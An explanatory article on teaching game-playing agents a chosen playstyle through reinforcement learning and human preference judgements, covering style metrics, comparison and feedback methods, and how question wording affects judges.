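# Training game agents to a playstyle from human preferences

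## What it takes to teach a game agent a playstyle

A game agent is a program that plays a game by choosing actions based on what it observes. It might control a rival car in a racing game or a squad-mate in a shooter. Studios have traditionally scripted this behavior by hand. The alternative is reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward.

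Reinforcement learning is good at producing agents that win, but designers often want a specific playstyle, which is a recurring way of playing that can differ between players who succeed equally often. People tend to recognize a style but struggle to write it down as a formula. Designers can instead train the agent on human judgements by showing someone two pieces of play, asking which is closer to the style, and turning many such answers into a reward.

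### Agents, policies and rewards

At each moment of play the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen or a list of distances to nearby objects, and outputs an action. The rule that connects the two is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. After each action the game also returns a number. If that number scores success at the game itself, such as finishing or winning, it is the task reward. The sum of these numbers over one playthrough is the return:

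$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. "Expected" means averaged over chance events in the game and any randomness in the policy. A new agent acts more or less at random. It plays the game many times, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to high returns.

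*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates different playstyles with a small grid game. The player starts at a flag on slippery ice and has to reach a finish line without sliding into a pit. The grid also has stars to collect and boxes that contain a star half the time. Reaching the line or falling into a pit ends the game. A beginner keeps well away from the pits, a speedrunner heads for the line, and an achievement hunter goes after the stars and boxes.

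Now put some numbers on it. They are inventions for the sake of the example, and no experiment produced them. Say that finishing earns 1 point minus 0.01 for every step taken, that a fall earns nothing, that stars earn nothing either, and that $\gamma$ is 1. Three policies are possible:

- The fast policy cuts close past the pits. It finishes in 10 steps but falls in one run out of eighteen, so its average task return is 17/18 × 0.90 = 0.85.
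- The careful policy takes the long way round in 30 steps and never falls, for a return of 0.70.
- The star-collecting policy wanders for 45 steps, also without falling, and gets 0.55.

Reinforcement learning on this reward should end up at the fast policy, because mixing in other styles lowers the expected return. Suppose the agent plays fast with probability $p$, carefully with probability $q$ and for the stars with probability $s$, where the three probabilities add up to 1. Its expected return is $0.85p + 0.70q + 0.55s$. Each careful run scores 0.15 less than a fast run, and each star-collecting run scores 0.30 less, so the expected return is highest at $p = 1$.

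The same holds well beyond toy examples. The standard formal model of such a game is the Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the general result: every such process has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Variety is never necessary for the top score. (This assumes an environment that does not adapt. Against a learning opponent in rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses.)

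If two routes earn the same task reward, which one the agent learns depends on chance during training. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation (Lin, 2025), points out that agents with the same reward and algorithm can end up behaving differently because of random starting weights and random sampling. Two training runs may well produce two styles that nobody chose.

The problem is worse in a game with many characters on screen. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005) warned in *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* that unless the method deliberately maintains diversity, traditional reinforcement learning would probably lead a population of similar characters to behave in much the same way, making the game boring.

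### Skill and style

Skill is how much task reward a policy collects, and style is how it collects that reward. According to Lin, style exists only where there are several viable options. Lin's example of a game without them is unrestricted Gomoku (five in a row), which is just an exercise in memory once players know the winning strategy for black. In Go, by contrast, professionals with comparable ratings still have recognisable ways of playing.

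Playstyles can be evenly matched, but this isn't guaranteed. In NERO, a research game in which players train squads of robots and send them into battle, one squad learned to chase the enemy and another to run away backwards while shooting. The chasers won six of their ten battles, lost three and drew one. Stanley and colleagues interpreted this as a slight advantage for chasing, but ten battles are too few to distinguish a slight advantage from none. A third squad, trained against a gun turret with its back to a wall, beat the chasers in all ten of their battles.

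Liu and colleagues made another comparison using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and common research test bed. The usual reward gives equal weight to staying healthy, moving forward and not wasting effort. An agent trained on it scored about 103. They then trained four more runners with different weights, as stand-ins for human players with different tastes, and scored them all on the original reward. The runner with no penalty for effort scored 125, the one with a tenfold penalty for effort scored 115, and the one with tenfold credit for moving forward scored 105. The fourth, which got no credit for moving forward, scored 2.

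Three runners with these styles earned more task reward than the agent trained on that reward, which suggests that this agent had not found the best policy. Another style lost nearly all of the task reward. In the ice game, playing carefully earns 0.15 less task reward, so further training on that reward will not make the agent careful. A designer who wants the careful style has to add a style reward, which scores how the agent plays.

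The obvious way to get a reward function for a playstyle is to write it by hand. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an article from around the start of 2021, describes an attempt to do this. The agent had to get around two walls to reach a goal, and it was rewarded for approaching the goal quickly. It took the shortest path, scraping along the walls. This scored well but looked nothing like a person playing, so the team added a penalty for being near a wall. When they gave the penalty too much weight, the agent swung out too far. In one misconfigured version, it went to the point farthest from any wall and stayed there instead of going to the goal.

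The team wanted the agent to move through the space more naturally, and "stay away from walls" was only a rough substitute for that. Writing a formula for "stealthy" or "boisterous" would be even harder, and much harder than picking the better of two recordings.

### Designer, judge and player

Teaching a game agent a playstyle involves people in three roles. The designer chooses the agent's style. The judge rates or compares samples of play. The player meets the finished agent in the game as an opponent, a partner or a background character.

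One person may hold several of these roles. The Microsoft Research team acted as the designers themselves, and in their method the designer is also the judge. They have not yet involved players, but list a user study as future work. They note that in larger studios, the people who decide how a character should come across are usually not the engineers who build its behaviour, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to learn reinforcement learning to make a guard more stealthy.

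Keeping the roles apart is useful even when one person fills them all, because each involves seeing different things. A judge who watches five seconds of the careful agent on the ice may approve of its caution, but a player stuck behind it for ten minutes may not.

In the ice game, a designer who wants a careful style might start by describing it in terms the team can check, such as staying two squares from any pit where the route allows it and not dawdling. The team then cuts recordings of play into clips of a few seconds, shows them to judges in pairs, and asks which clip is more careful. Each choice is one comparison. The team checks the comparisons before using them, for instance by repeating some pairs and measuring how often different judges agree. Next it fits a reward model, which predicts a score for new play from the judgements, and tests it on comparisons it kept back. The share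 the model gets right is its preference accuracy. The agent then trains on the task reward and the learned style reward together, while the team tracks whether it still reaches the line and how closely its measured play matches the description (its style adherence). If the agent is too timid, the designer makes it slightly less cautious. Finally, people play with the agent, and the team finds out whether they are willing to do so again, which is early evidence of acceptance.

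The reward model is needed because training involves far more play than people can judge. Liu and colleagues trained their agents for five million steps before starting on style. In practice, the middle steps of the procedure repeat. In the Microsoft Research prototype, an agent that can already do the task produces some play, the designer compares segments of it, a reward network learns from the choices, the agent trains a bit more, and its new play goes back to the designer.

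Fifty comparisons were enough to teach their agent to keep away from the walls. That is encouraging, but the result covers one simple style in one simple room, and the team expected harder cases to need more comparisons. They could also measure this style directly, counting training as a success if the agent reached the goal in acceptable time and kept a large enough average distance from the nearest wall.

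### From sliders to comparisons

People were training game characters with feedback and examples well before this research. Stanley and colleagues name two commercial forerunners, the Tamagotchi virtual pet and the god game *Black & White*, in which the player trains a creature with positive or negative feedback. They also mention experiments from 2001 in which van Lent and Laird trained agents for the shooter *Quake II* by human example.

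NERO went further and made training the point of the game. The project began at the University of Texas at Austin in October 2003, and a first playable version was ready in May 2004. The player acts as a drill instructor for 50 robots, placing walls, flags and enemies on a field and then setting a row of sliders. Each slider stands for one measurable behaviour, such as approaching the enemy, hitting a target, getting hit or staying with friends, and the player can set it to reward or to punish. The game computes each robot's fitness as

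$$F = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $w_i$ is the slider's level and $z_i$ is how many standard deviations the robot is above or below the squad's average on that behaviour. The standardising puts a count of hits and a distance in metres on the same scale. Task reward and style reward are mixed together here, since "hit the target" and "keep away from the enemy" are just two sliders in the same row.

The learning method is neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks instead of adjusting a single one. Every robot has its own small network, which starts with random weights. Every 20 ticks of the game clock, the program replaces a poor performer that has played for at least 500 ticks with a mutated offspring of two better ones. It also groups similar networks into species and divides each robot's fitness by the size of its species, so that one successful solution cannot take over the squad. This addresses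 the sameness that NERO's developers feared from traditional methods. *Computational Intelligence in Games* (Miikkulainen, Bryant and colleagues) describes the general idea as using human knowledge to guide evolution, so that the designer controls what kinds of solution emerge.

Starting from random networks, 90% of the robots learned to run up to an enemy in just under 100 seconds on average over ten runs, with success judged partly by eye. Some robots habitually passed the target on the left and others on the right. When the player punished robots only for being near the enemy, some unexpectedly learned to run away backwards, which let them keep shooting. Aiming took a long time to evolve and was unpleasant to watch, so the team scripted it instead.

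*Real-Time Evolution of Neural Networks in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley et al., 2006) stresses that people with no knowledge of AI could train agents this way. The evidence that people enjoyed it is weaker, because the participants in the first tournament, who called the game engrossing, were NERO's own programmers.

Somebody has to think of a slider before a player can use it. A player could ask NERO's robots to disperse, because there was a slider for that, but could not ask them to look nervous. Comparisons remove this limit, because the judge only has to see the difference between two clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues published a method for learning a reward from such choices, and it became the usual starting point. Microsoft Research then used a designer as the judge. More recently, Liu and colleagues removed the need for a judge. Their reward model learns by comparing ten recorded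 episodes in the wanted style with the agent's own play, and the recording always counts as better.

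## Describing a playstyle so that it can be checked

A designer who wants an agent to "play cautiously" first needs a description that a program can test against logs of play. The team can then reject plainly wrong agents without asking anyone to watch a clip, and can later compute style adherence. The description can use counts of what the agent does and where it goes, results such as coins collected or damage taken from falls and from enemies, or a comparison of the agent's decisions with those of a reference player in similar situations.

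### Counting actions and places

Suppose a tester plays a platform game in the style the designer wants, and two agents are candidates for release. The table gives the hypothetical share of time steps each of them spends on three actions.

| | Walking | Running | Jumping | Mean squared difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (the tester) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |
| Agent A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
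| Agent B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0017 |

The last column is the average of the squared differences from the target across the three actions. For A this is (0.3² + 0.3² + 0²)/3 = 0.06, and for B it is (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²)/3 ≈ 0.0017, so B is much closer to the target. The same calculation works for locations if the team divides the level into zones and compares the share of time spent in each.

Whether 0.0017 is close enough depends on how much the tester's own play varies between sessions. If two sessions by the same tester differ by 0.002, nobody should expect an agent to match the tester more closely than B does.

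Counts are easy to collect and designers can read them, but they can mislead when a level gives players different opportunities. *Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, 2026) points out that a player who never picks up an item may not want it, or may never have had the chance. Its logs for a scrolling shooter therefore record the choices available at each decision as well as the one the player made. With such a log, a designer can replace "took the safe route 12 times" with "took the safe route on 12 of the 15 occasions when there was one". When Lu and colleagues deleted the available choices from the logs, estimates of traits that depend on opportunity got worse.

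### Skill, style and results

Results are easy to log, but they reflect both skill and style. A player who takes little fall damage might be cautious or just skilled. Lin adds that different results don't always reflect different decisions, since the same policy can score differently with a weaker partner or a luckier start.

Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues (2019), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, had to distinguish skill from style when they built agents to help develop games at Electronic Arts. They defined skill as how efficiently an agent completes its task. They defined style as how the player engages with the game and what makes the player enjoy it, and admitted that this definition was vague.

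Their four case studies needed different mixtures of skill and style. For *The Sims Mobile*, a life simulation, designers wanted to know whether the game's careers were about equally hard to complete. An agent that finished a career in few actions was enough, so the team used A\*, a standard search algorithm, and no learning. They specified style only through the goal they gave the search. In another mobile game, the question was how a competent player would progress through the first few minutes. This is also mostly a matter of skill, and the team left rewards for different playstyles to future work.

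For an open-world shooter, by contrast, the designer wanted agents that could play aggressively, sneakily, as a sniper or as an explorer, and did not ask for any particular level of performance. Zhao and colleagues dropped the reward and had the agent copy short demonstrations.

The last study, of a two-a-side ball game, shows how results can hide a playstyle. The researchers first trained an agent alongside a weak scripted partner. The agent became an attacker that scored 54% of the points in the match, while its partner scored 20% and had the ball 18% of the time. The researchers then trained a second agent with the same reward, but with the attacker as its partner. It became a defender that protected the net, won the ball back and passed it forward. It scored 26% of the points and had the ball 22% of the time, figures the paper describes as similar to the weak scripted player's. Points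 and possession can't distinguish a useful defender from a poor attacker, so the researchers would have to count recoveries and passes too.

### Comparing decisions in like situations

Counts of actions can also mislead, because they ignore the situation in which an agent takes each action. In a level where half of all steps are beside a pit and half are on open ground, one agent might walk beside the pits and run in the open, while another does the reverse. Both walk half the time and run half the time, so their frequency distance is zero, but only the first is cautious. Comparing what the agents do in the same kind of situation avoids this problem.

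Lin does this with a measure called Playstyle Distance, first published in 2021 and extended in the 2025 dissertation. It takes two recordings of play and works as follows:

1. Each recording becomes a list of observations, each paired with the action the player took.
2. A neural network sorts the observations into discrete states. Raw screens almost never repeat exactly, so the network compresses each one into one of about a million codes (2²⁰). During training it has to redraw the screen from the code and also predict the player's action, which pushes it to keep details that matter to decisions.
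3. The program keeps only the states that occur in both recordings, usually at least twice in each.
4. In each shared state it works out how often each player chose each action, and computes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is based on the least cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between actions.
5. It averages these distances, giving more weight to states that come up often.

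Since the two players meet the shared states at different rates, the last step is done once with each player's rates:

$$d(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(A \mid B) + d(B \mid A)\right]$$

Here $d(A \mid B)$ is the average weighted by how often B visited each state, and $d(B \mid A)$ is weighted by A's visits. For the two agents at the pits, say that the distance between walking and running is 1. The distance between the agents is then 1 both beside the pits and in the open, so it is 1 overall.

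Predicting actions in step 2 is essential. In the racing simulator TORCS, recordings shared an average of 1.4 states when the network only redrew the screen, compared with about 187 for the full version.

Lin tested the measure by using it to find the stored recording closest to each new one. A match counted as correct if both recordings came from the same player or style.

| Game | Who played | Candidates | Correct |
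|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS, racing | Scripted drivers with five target speeds and five levels of noise in their control | 25 | 69.7% |
| RGSK, racing | People keeping to a set style, such as drifting or braking in corners | 6 in each of four tests | 93.1–99.8% |
| Seven Atari games | Agents from four learning algorithms, five training runs each | 20 | 79.7–98.7% |
| 2048, a number puzzle | Ten snapshots of one agent during training | 10 | 98.9% |
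| Go | People, with 100 games for each recording, first ten moves only | 200 | 97.0% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no style labels, but in the 2048 and Go tests the program may be recognising skill as well as style. The 2048 snapshots come from successive stages of training, and the Go players range from 1-dan to 9-dan. The RGSK test is closest to a designer's problem, because people deliberately drove in a particular way.

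The method also needs many games from each player. With five Go games per player instead of 100, accuracy on the opening moves drops from 97.0% to 11.5%. On whole games, also with five per player, Lin's best variant identified 22.0% of players, while another method trained specifically to tell Go players apart identified 46.5%.

A cautious player and a reckless one may also go to different places, leaving few shared states to compare. Little overlap can indicate different styles, but it can also happen by chance. Playstyle Similarity, a 2024 extension, treats it as a sign of different styles. It rescales each distance $d$, converts it to a similarity of $e^{-d}$, and counts every unshared state as zero. This improved identification in several games, but accuracy fell to 71.3% in 2048, where new tiles appear at random.

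### Testing the measure itself

A measure of style adherence has to identify the right player, and its score also has to worsen steadily as the agent moves away from the target. Lin checked this with the TORCS drivers, taking the slowest and smoothest as the reference. Similarity to that driver should fall each time the speed or the noise goes up. Playstyle Similarity got the order right along nine rows or columns of the grid, and Playstyle Distance along only three or four. With a reference driver from the middle of the grid, Playstyle Similarity got three right and Playstyle Distance two. Small drops in Playstyle Distance during training are therefore weak evidence that an agent is getting closer to the target style.

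Lu and colleagues turned this kind of check into a formal test, which a team can copy for its own measure of caution. They write a scripted bot with a parameter for the trait and run it at six settings, five times each with different random seeds. They accept the parameter only if it passes three conditions:

- The chosen measure rises or falls consistently with the parameter, with a rank correlation of at least 0.6.
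- Measures of the other traits do not drift along with it.
- The differences between settings are larger than the differences between seeds.

The measure must also have played no part in defining the parameter. Otherwise, a bot programmed to stay two squares from every pit would pass a test of whether it does so. All four traits tested (dodging, collecting, aggression and skilful use of abilities) passed. However, scripted bots behave much more regularly than people, and the study with human players was a pilot with 12 participants.

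The same study tested whether a large language model could replace hand-built measures by reading the logs. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, beat hand-written rules on most traits, but ordinary regression on counted features was better overall. A team that can count the relevant features therefore has little reason to start with a language model.

### Inferring personas from play

Designers often describe a style by naming a type of player, or persona, such as a treasure hunter. *Predicting Personas Using Mechanic Frequencies and Game State Traces* (Green, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) infers personas from recordings of people playing *MiniDungeons 2*, a turn-based dungeon game. It starts with three scripted agents: a Runner that heads for the exit, a Monster Killer and a Treasure Collector. A program replays a person's game and compares each move with the one each agent would make.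 The action agreement ratio, a measure that dates from 2014, is the share of moves on which the person and the agent agree. If the ratio is above 50%, the recording is labelled with that agent's persona.

Just over a third of the 565 recordings matched exactly one persona: 144 matched only the Runner, 64 only the Treasure Collector and two only the Monster Killer. Another 117 matched all three, and 82 matched none. Monsters in this game come to the player, so treasure collectors end up killing them too. A designer who asks for a "monster killer" in such a game may be asking for a style that hardly exists on its own.

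Replaying every move is slow, so Green and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the labels. One used only how often each of 17 game events happened and labeled 70.0% of new recordings correctly. Another used the sequence of the player's immediate surroundings and labeled 72.6% correctly. Event counts therefore worked nearly as well as the full sequence for personas that amount to a goal.

Before playing, participants answered questions about how they usually play, and the team turned the answers into persona labels. These agreed with the labels from actual play 47.3% of the time for the Runner, 59.1% for the Treasure Collector and 50.4% for the Monster Killer, about as often as a coin toss. The players may still have been right about themselves, since the questions were about their general habits and the game was new to them. But a team shouldn't assume that recordings from self-described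 cautious players show caution. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also warns that a measure of cautious play may predict that someone will avoid danger without reflecting a stable personality trait. This matters less for building an agent, because the designer only needs the behaviour.

Newer systems start from a written persona and train an agent to match it. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) trained a single policy on descriptions drawn from a set of 300 characters for a life simulation. The training rewards the policy when a second network can identify the persona from its play. When Hong removed this reward, identification of new personas fell to chance, although the task reward held steady or rose. The same happened in three other multi-agent games, even though the personas' action distributions stayed as far apart as before or moved further apart.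 So agents can differ measurably from one another without playing the personas the designer wrote. A team should measure how far each agent is from its requested style, not just how far apart the agents are.

### Order, timing and the need for judges

Return to the tester who walks, runs and jumps in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two more agents match these shares exactly over ten steps:

- Agent C: walk, walk, walk, walk, walk, run, run, run, jump, jump
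- Agent D: walk, run, walk, jump, walk, run, walk, jump, walk, run

The mean squared difference is zero for both. To a viewer, C builds up speed and leaps, while D twitches.

In their shooter study, Zhao and colleagues sketched a distance that detects this. It compares how often short sequences of consecutive actions occur, with a setting that gives longer sequences more or less weight. The lists above for C and D each contain nine pairs of consecutive actions. The only kind of pair they share is a walk followed by a run, which occurs once in C's list and three times in D's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of pairs is about 0.82, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

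Research on player behaviour has moved in the same direction. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) describes how early large studies grouped players of games such as *Destiny* and *Battlefield 2* by totals, which don't preserve the order of events. Later work looked for common sequences of events or used neural networks to summarise whole recordings.

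The order of actions still leaves out timing. Two agents may both stop at an edge and then jump, one after a tenth of a second and the other after a full second, and only the slower one seems to hesitate. A sufficiently fine-grained log can capture this difference. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (2026) uses timing, along with motor habits and tactics, to check whether the same person has been playing on a *Counter-Strike 2* account. But detecting a difference in timing does not establish that one of the agents looks nervous.

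A designer can check from logs whether an agent keeps away from edges, collects every coin or attacks first. Judging whether it comes across as nervous, confident, menacing or natural takes more than logs alone, because those words describe a viewer's impression, so the designer also needs human judges. Zhao's team had the same problem with fun and immersion, and had designers play with the agents to find out whether the experience was the one they intended. Checking whether an agent is "cautious" takes both logs and judges. The log records its distance from the pit, but someone has to watch it pause at the edge and say whether it looks careful or stuck.

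## Collecting people's judgements of play

Designers, players or paid raters can judge whether an agent's play fits a style, for example whether it looks careful when it pauses at the edge of a pit. Designers know which style they want but rarely have time to label hundreds of clips. Players may judge by their own taste instead of the designer's intention. Paid raters have the time, but they need instruction and checking.

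Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, recruited people online for a small delivery game where a vehicle gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants learned the rules, compared 50 pairs of short routes and took a comprehension test. In one experiment, the team discarded the answers of 33 of the 60 participants, who failed the test or preferred a route that ended with the vehicle hitting a sheep. The pay was $3.75 per session, or 7.5 cents per comparison. If the team paid all 60 people, each usable comparison cost about 17 cents.

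Some judges also use their answers to try to teach the agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people answered differently when they believed a system would learn from their answers. A judge who thinks the ice agent has become too timid might pick the reckless clip to correct it, even when asked which clip is more careful.

### Scores, comparisons and groups

A judge can score a single clip, such as 7 out of 10 for caution, or choose the more cautious of two clips. A score carries more information, but people find it hard to score consistently, according to earlier research cited in *The Role of Feedback Variety in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Makarov, 2024). A comparison takes less effort but gives only an order. As a compromise, a judge can compare two clips and then say whether the difference is slight or large. Makarov's bachelor's thesis tested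 all three forms, but it computed the answers from the true reward instead of asking people, so it offers no new evidence on how much effort each form takes.

The drawback of comparisons is that training needs a lot of them. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method of Christiano and colleagues took over 700 comparisons to teach a robot something as simple as walking forward. They also object that the judge cannot choose which clips to compare.

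Their alternative shows all the recorded behaviours in a circular tree, with similar ones grouped on the same branch. The judge picks two groups, moves or removes clips that don't belong, and chooses the group closer to the desired behaviour. In an evaluation with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairwise comparison. In a separate simulation on six robot tasks, it raised the trained agents' returns by 69%.

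When people judge groups of clips, the number of preferences can grow faster than the information they provide. An earlier tool by Zhang and colleagues turned a choice between groups of $m$ and $n$ clips into $m \times n$ comparisons. Choosing five clips of careful play over four of reckless play would therefore count as 20 comparisons, although the judge made one decision and may have barely looked at some of the clips. Kompatscher and colleagues build their data differently, but a team using groups should still count decisions as well as preferences.

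### Praise, marks and demonstrations

Judges can also react while the agent is playing. The best-known method of this kind is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describe how it works:

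1. The trainer watches the agent and gives +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval or 0 for neither.
2. People react late, so the program works out which earlier actions the feedback refers to.
3. A model learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation.
4. The agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback.

Live feedback can single out one action, such as a step beside a pit, but it works less well for a style like building up speed and then leaping, where no single action deserves the praise. It also requires the trainer's constant attention. In the original method, the predicted feedback replaces the task reward, so the trainer has to reward progress as well as style. Later versions combine predicted feedback with the task reward. One trains a TAMER agent alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner and uses a weighted average of their policies.

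A harder problem is that people judge an agent relative to how it currently plays, a finding from 2017 that the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as central. A trainer may label the same action in the same place three different ways, praising the ice agent the first time it stays one square from a pit, saying nothing the tenth time, and later disapproving because it should now stay two squares away. Trainers' attention also varies. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which Knox and colleagues made an agent play worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down, which drew more feedback but hurt the agent's performance. A team can also convert live scores into comparisons afterwards.

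People can also mark moments in a recording. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained agents in a simulated 3D playhouse to follow people's instructions, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters watched five-minute recordings and marked each moment when the agent made progress or went wrong. The team chose this over comparing whole sessions because the tasks and conversations differed too much between sessions.

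A positive mark between two moments meant that the later one was better, and a negative mark meant the opposite. The team ignored pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. Raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 recordings, or about 14 per recording. When people gave the trained agents instructions live, the agents succeeded about 92% as often as humans in the same role. Agents trained on hand-written rewards did well on scripted tests but struggled with real people.

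Few game teams could collect millions of marks. Progress is also a poor measure of style, because an agent can be equally careful from its first step to its last. A team could instead have judges mark careful and careless moments, which would show where in the recording they saw the style.

A demonstration shows the agent what to do in particular situations, and Zhao and colleagues used short ones to give their shooter agents a style. But the person has to be able to play that way, and a designer can recognise an expert speedrun without being able to perform one. DeepMind's team also combined watching with demonstrating by having a second person take control when the agent was failing and then hand it back. On the ice, a designer could do this whenever the agent drifts towards a pit, so that each recording would contain the mistake and its correction.

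### Picking from ready-made behaviours

A person can also build a style from behaviours that somebody else has already trained. In *MarioMix*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) made a tool for this in a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* They wrote 11 reward functions by hand and trained a policy for each. The rewards combined four traits: finishing quickly or slowly, avoiding enemies or killing them, collecting coins or ignoring them, and jumping a lot or very little.

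The tool divides a level into three, five or ten segments, and the developer assigns one of eleven policies to each. Five segments allow 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations, but these differ only in where Mario shows each of the eleven behaviours.

The developer first sees clips of two randomly chosen policies. If neither is right, the developer can press a "more" button to find another policy similar to one they like. They can also play the level themselves, and the tool returns the two policies that most resemble their play. Both searches measure similarity by the mean squared difference in how often each action and each game state occurs.

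Two professional developers with no academic knowledge of machine learning each spent 40 to 60 minutes using the tool remotely to create bots for playtesting three levels. They rated the bots' resemblance to what they had envisioned as "some resemblance" or "very similar", the middle two of four options ranging from "not similar at all" to "a perfect match". Both said they would like such a tool for their own games.

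The developers usually tried the suggested policies first, then the "more" button, and only then a demonstration. The "more" button led them to styles they hadn't thought of using for tests. Demonstrations were useful in most cases but couldn't reproduce a specific sequence of events. One developer wanted Mario to kill a turtle-like Koopa Troopa and then hit its shell to kill the other enemies, but counts of actions and states can't express that sequence. The developers also wanted to draw the segment boundaries themselves.

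Both developers preferred the middle of the three settings, where clips averaged 5.2 seconds. With ten segments, they found the clips too short to assess a style, and with three they had too little control over particular parts of the level. The paper lists mean lengths of 2.5 seconds for three segments and 8.7 seconds for ten, but more segments should mean shorter clips, so these two figures are probably swapped. The developers watched two clips side by side for a first impression, which made unwanted traits easy to spot, and then watched clips one at a time when looking for a particular feature.

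Two participants are enough to show that professionals can use such a tool without training in machine learning, and to expose concrete problems like the fixed segments, but not to show what most developers would prefer. If two developers each picked one of the three settings at random, there would be a one in nine chance that both picked the middle one. Even when two out of two people like something, the share who like it in the wider population could plausibly be as low as 22% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The study also didn't compare the tool with any other, and the developers were rating bots they had made themselves.

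Choosing from a menu takes the designer little effort, but somebody has to create the options first. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi acknowledge that adapting the tool to another game would take a machine learning expert.

### What to show

Clips of about five seconds are a reasonable starting point for the icy grid, but the best length depends on how long it takes to see the style. A second may be enough to see an agent step next to a pit. People can tell a careful pause from a stuck agent only if the clip shows the approach, the pause and what happens next. Longer clips take more time to watch and make it harder for the reward model to learn which part led to the judgement.

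Both clips should start from the same situation, or the judge may prefer one agent only because its situation was easier. In their later experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started both routes in each pair from the same square and kept most of them to three moves. DeepMind's team warned that long interactions can diverge until they are no longer comparable, even when they start the same way.

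The agent also has to be reasonably competent before anyone judges its style. DeepMind (2022) explains that without initial training on human examples, its agents acted entirely at random and were almost impossible to interact with. On the ice, judges can't assess how cautious an agent is if it falls into every pit.

### Wording the question

The question "Which do you prefer?" is ambiguous. Suppose that in one clip the ice agent rushes past a pit, gets lucky and gains a lot of ground, while in the other it takes the long way round and gains less. A person would choose the first clip if they were judging results, but the second if they were judging decisions.

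The program that learns from the answers has to assume one or the other. The usual assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, according to whatever they privately value. An alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

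Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return from situation $s_t$ if the agent plays perfectly from then on. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a_t$ and then plays perfectly. A step that lowers the best achievable return from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 0.05 to the regret, even if the game still turns out well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision either way.

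The researchers tested whether instructions could make people's answers fit one of these assumptions. Everyone learned the delivery game's point values, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to value. Each group below is compared with a control group that did not get the change.

| What the team changed | People per group | Closer to the sum-of-rewards assumption? | Closer to the regret assumption? |
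|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the sum or the regret for each route | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Displaying the numbers isn't practical because it requires the reward that the team is trying to learn. Teaching is practical but tiring. People who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect this is why the training had no effect in the second game.

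Changing the question people are asked is the easiest option. In one experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", a second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The rewording changed people's answers only slightly, but rewards learned from the answers to either reworded question led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

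Other attempts to influence people's answers had unintended effects. Teaching people to add up rewards made their answers fit the assumption that they judge play by its total reward, but the reward learned from those answers performed worse than the one learned from the control group's. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question was meant to draw attention to both the rewards and the final position, but it significantly shifted answers towards regret. A team should therefore pilot its wording before collecting hundreds of answers.

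The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because the tests on question wording treat each answer as a separate observation, although every participant gave 50. The delivery game also had known point values to check answers against, and no such standard exists for "careful" play. Still, asking about decisions makes sense for a cautious style, since an agent that takes a needless risk and survives has not been careful.

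### Choosing which clips to pair

Two hundred clips make 19,900 possible pairs, so a program has to select a few. One common method trains several reward models on the answers so far and picks pairs on which their predictions differ. If the predictions already agree, another answer is unlikely to change the models much. But the predictions may also differ because the clips are almost identical or because little happens in them, so the method can select pairs for which a person's answer may be close to random.

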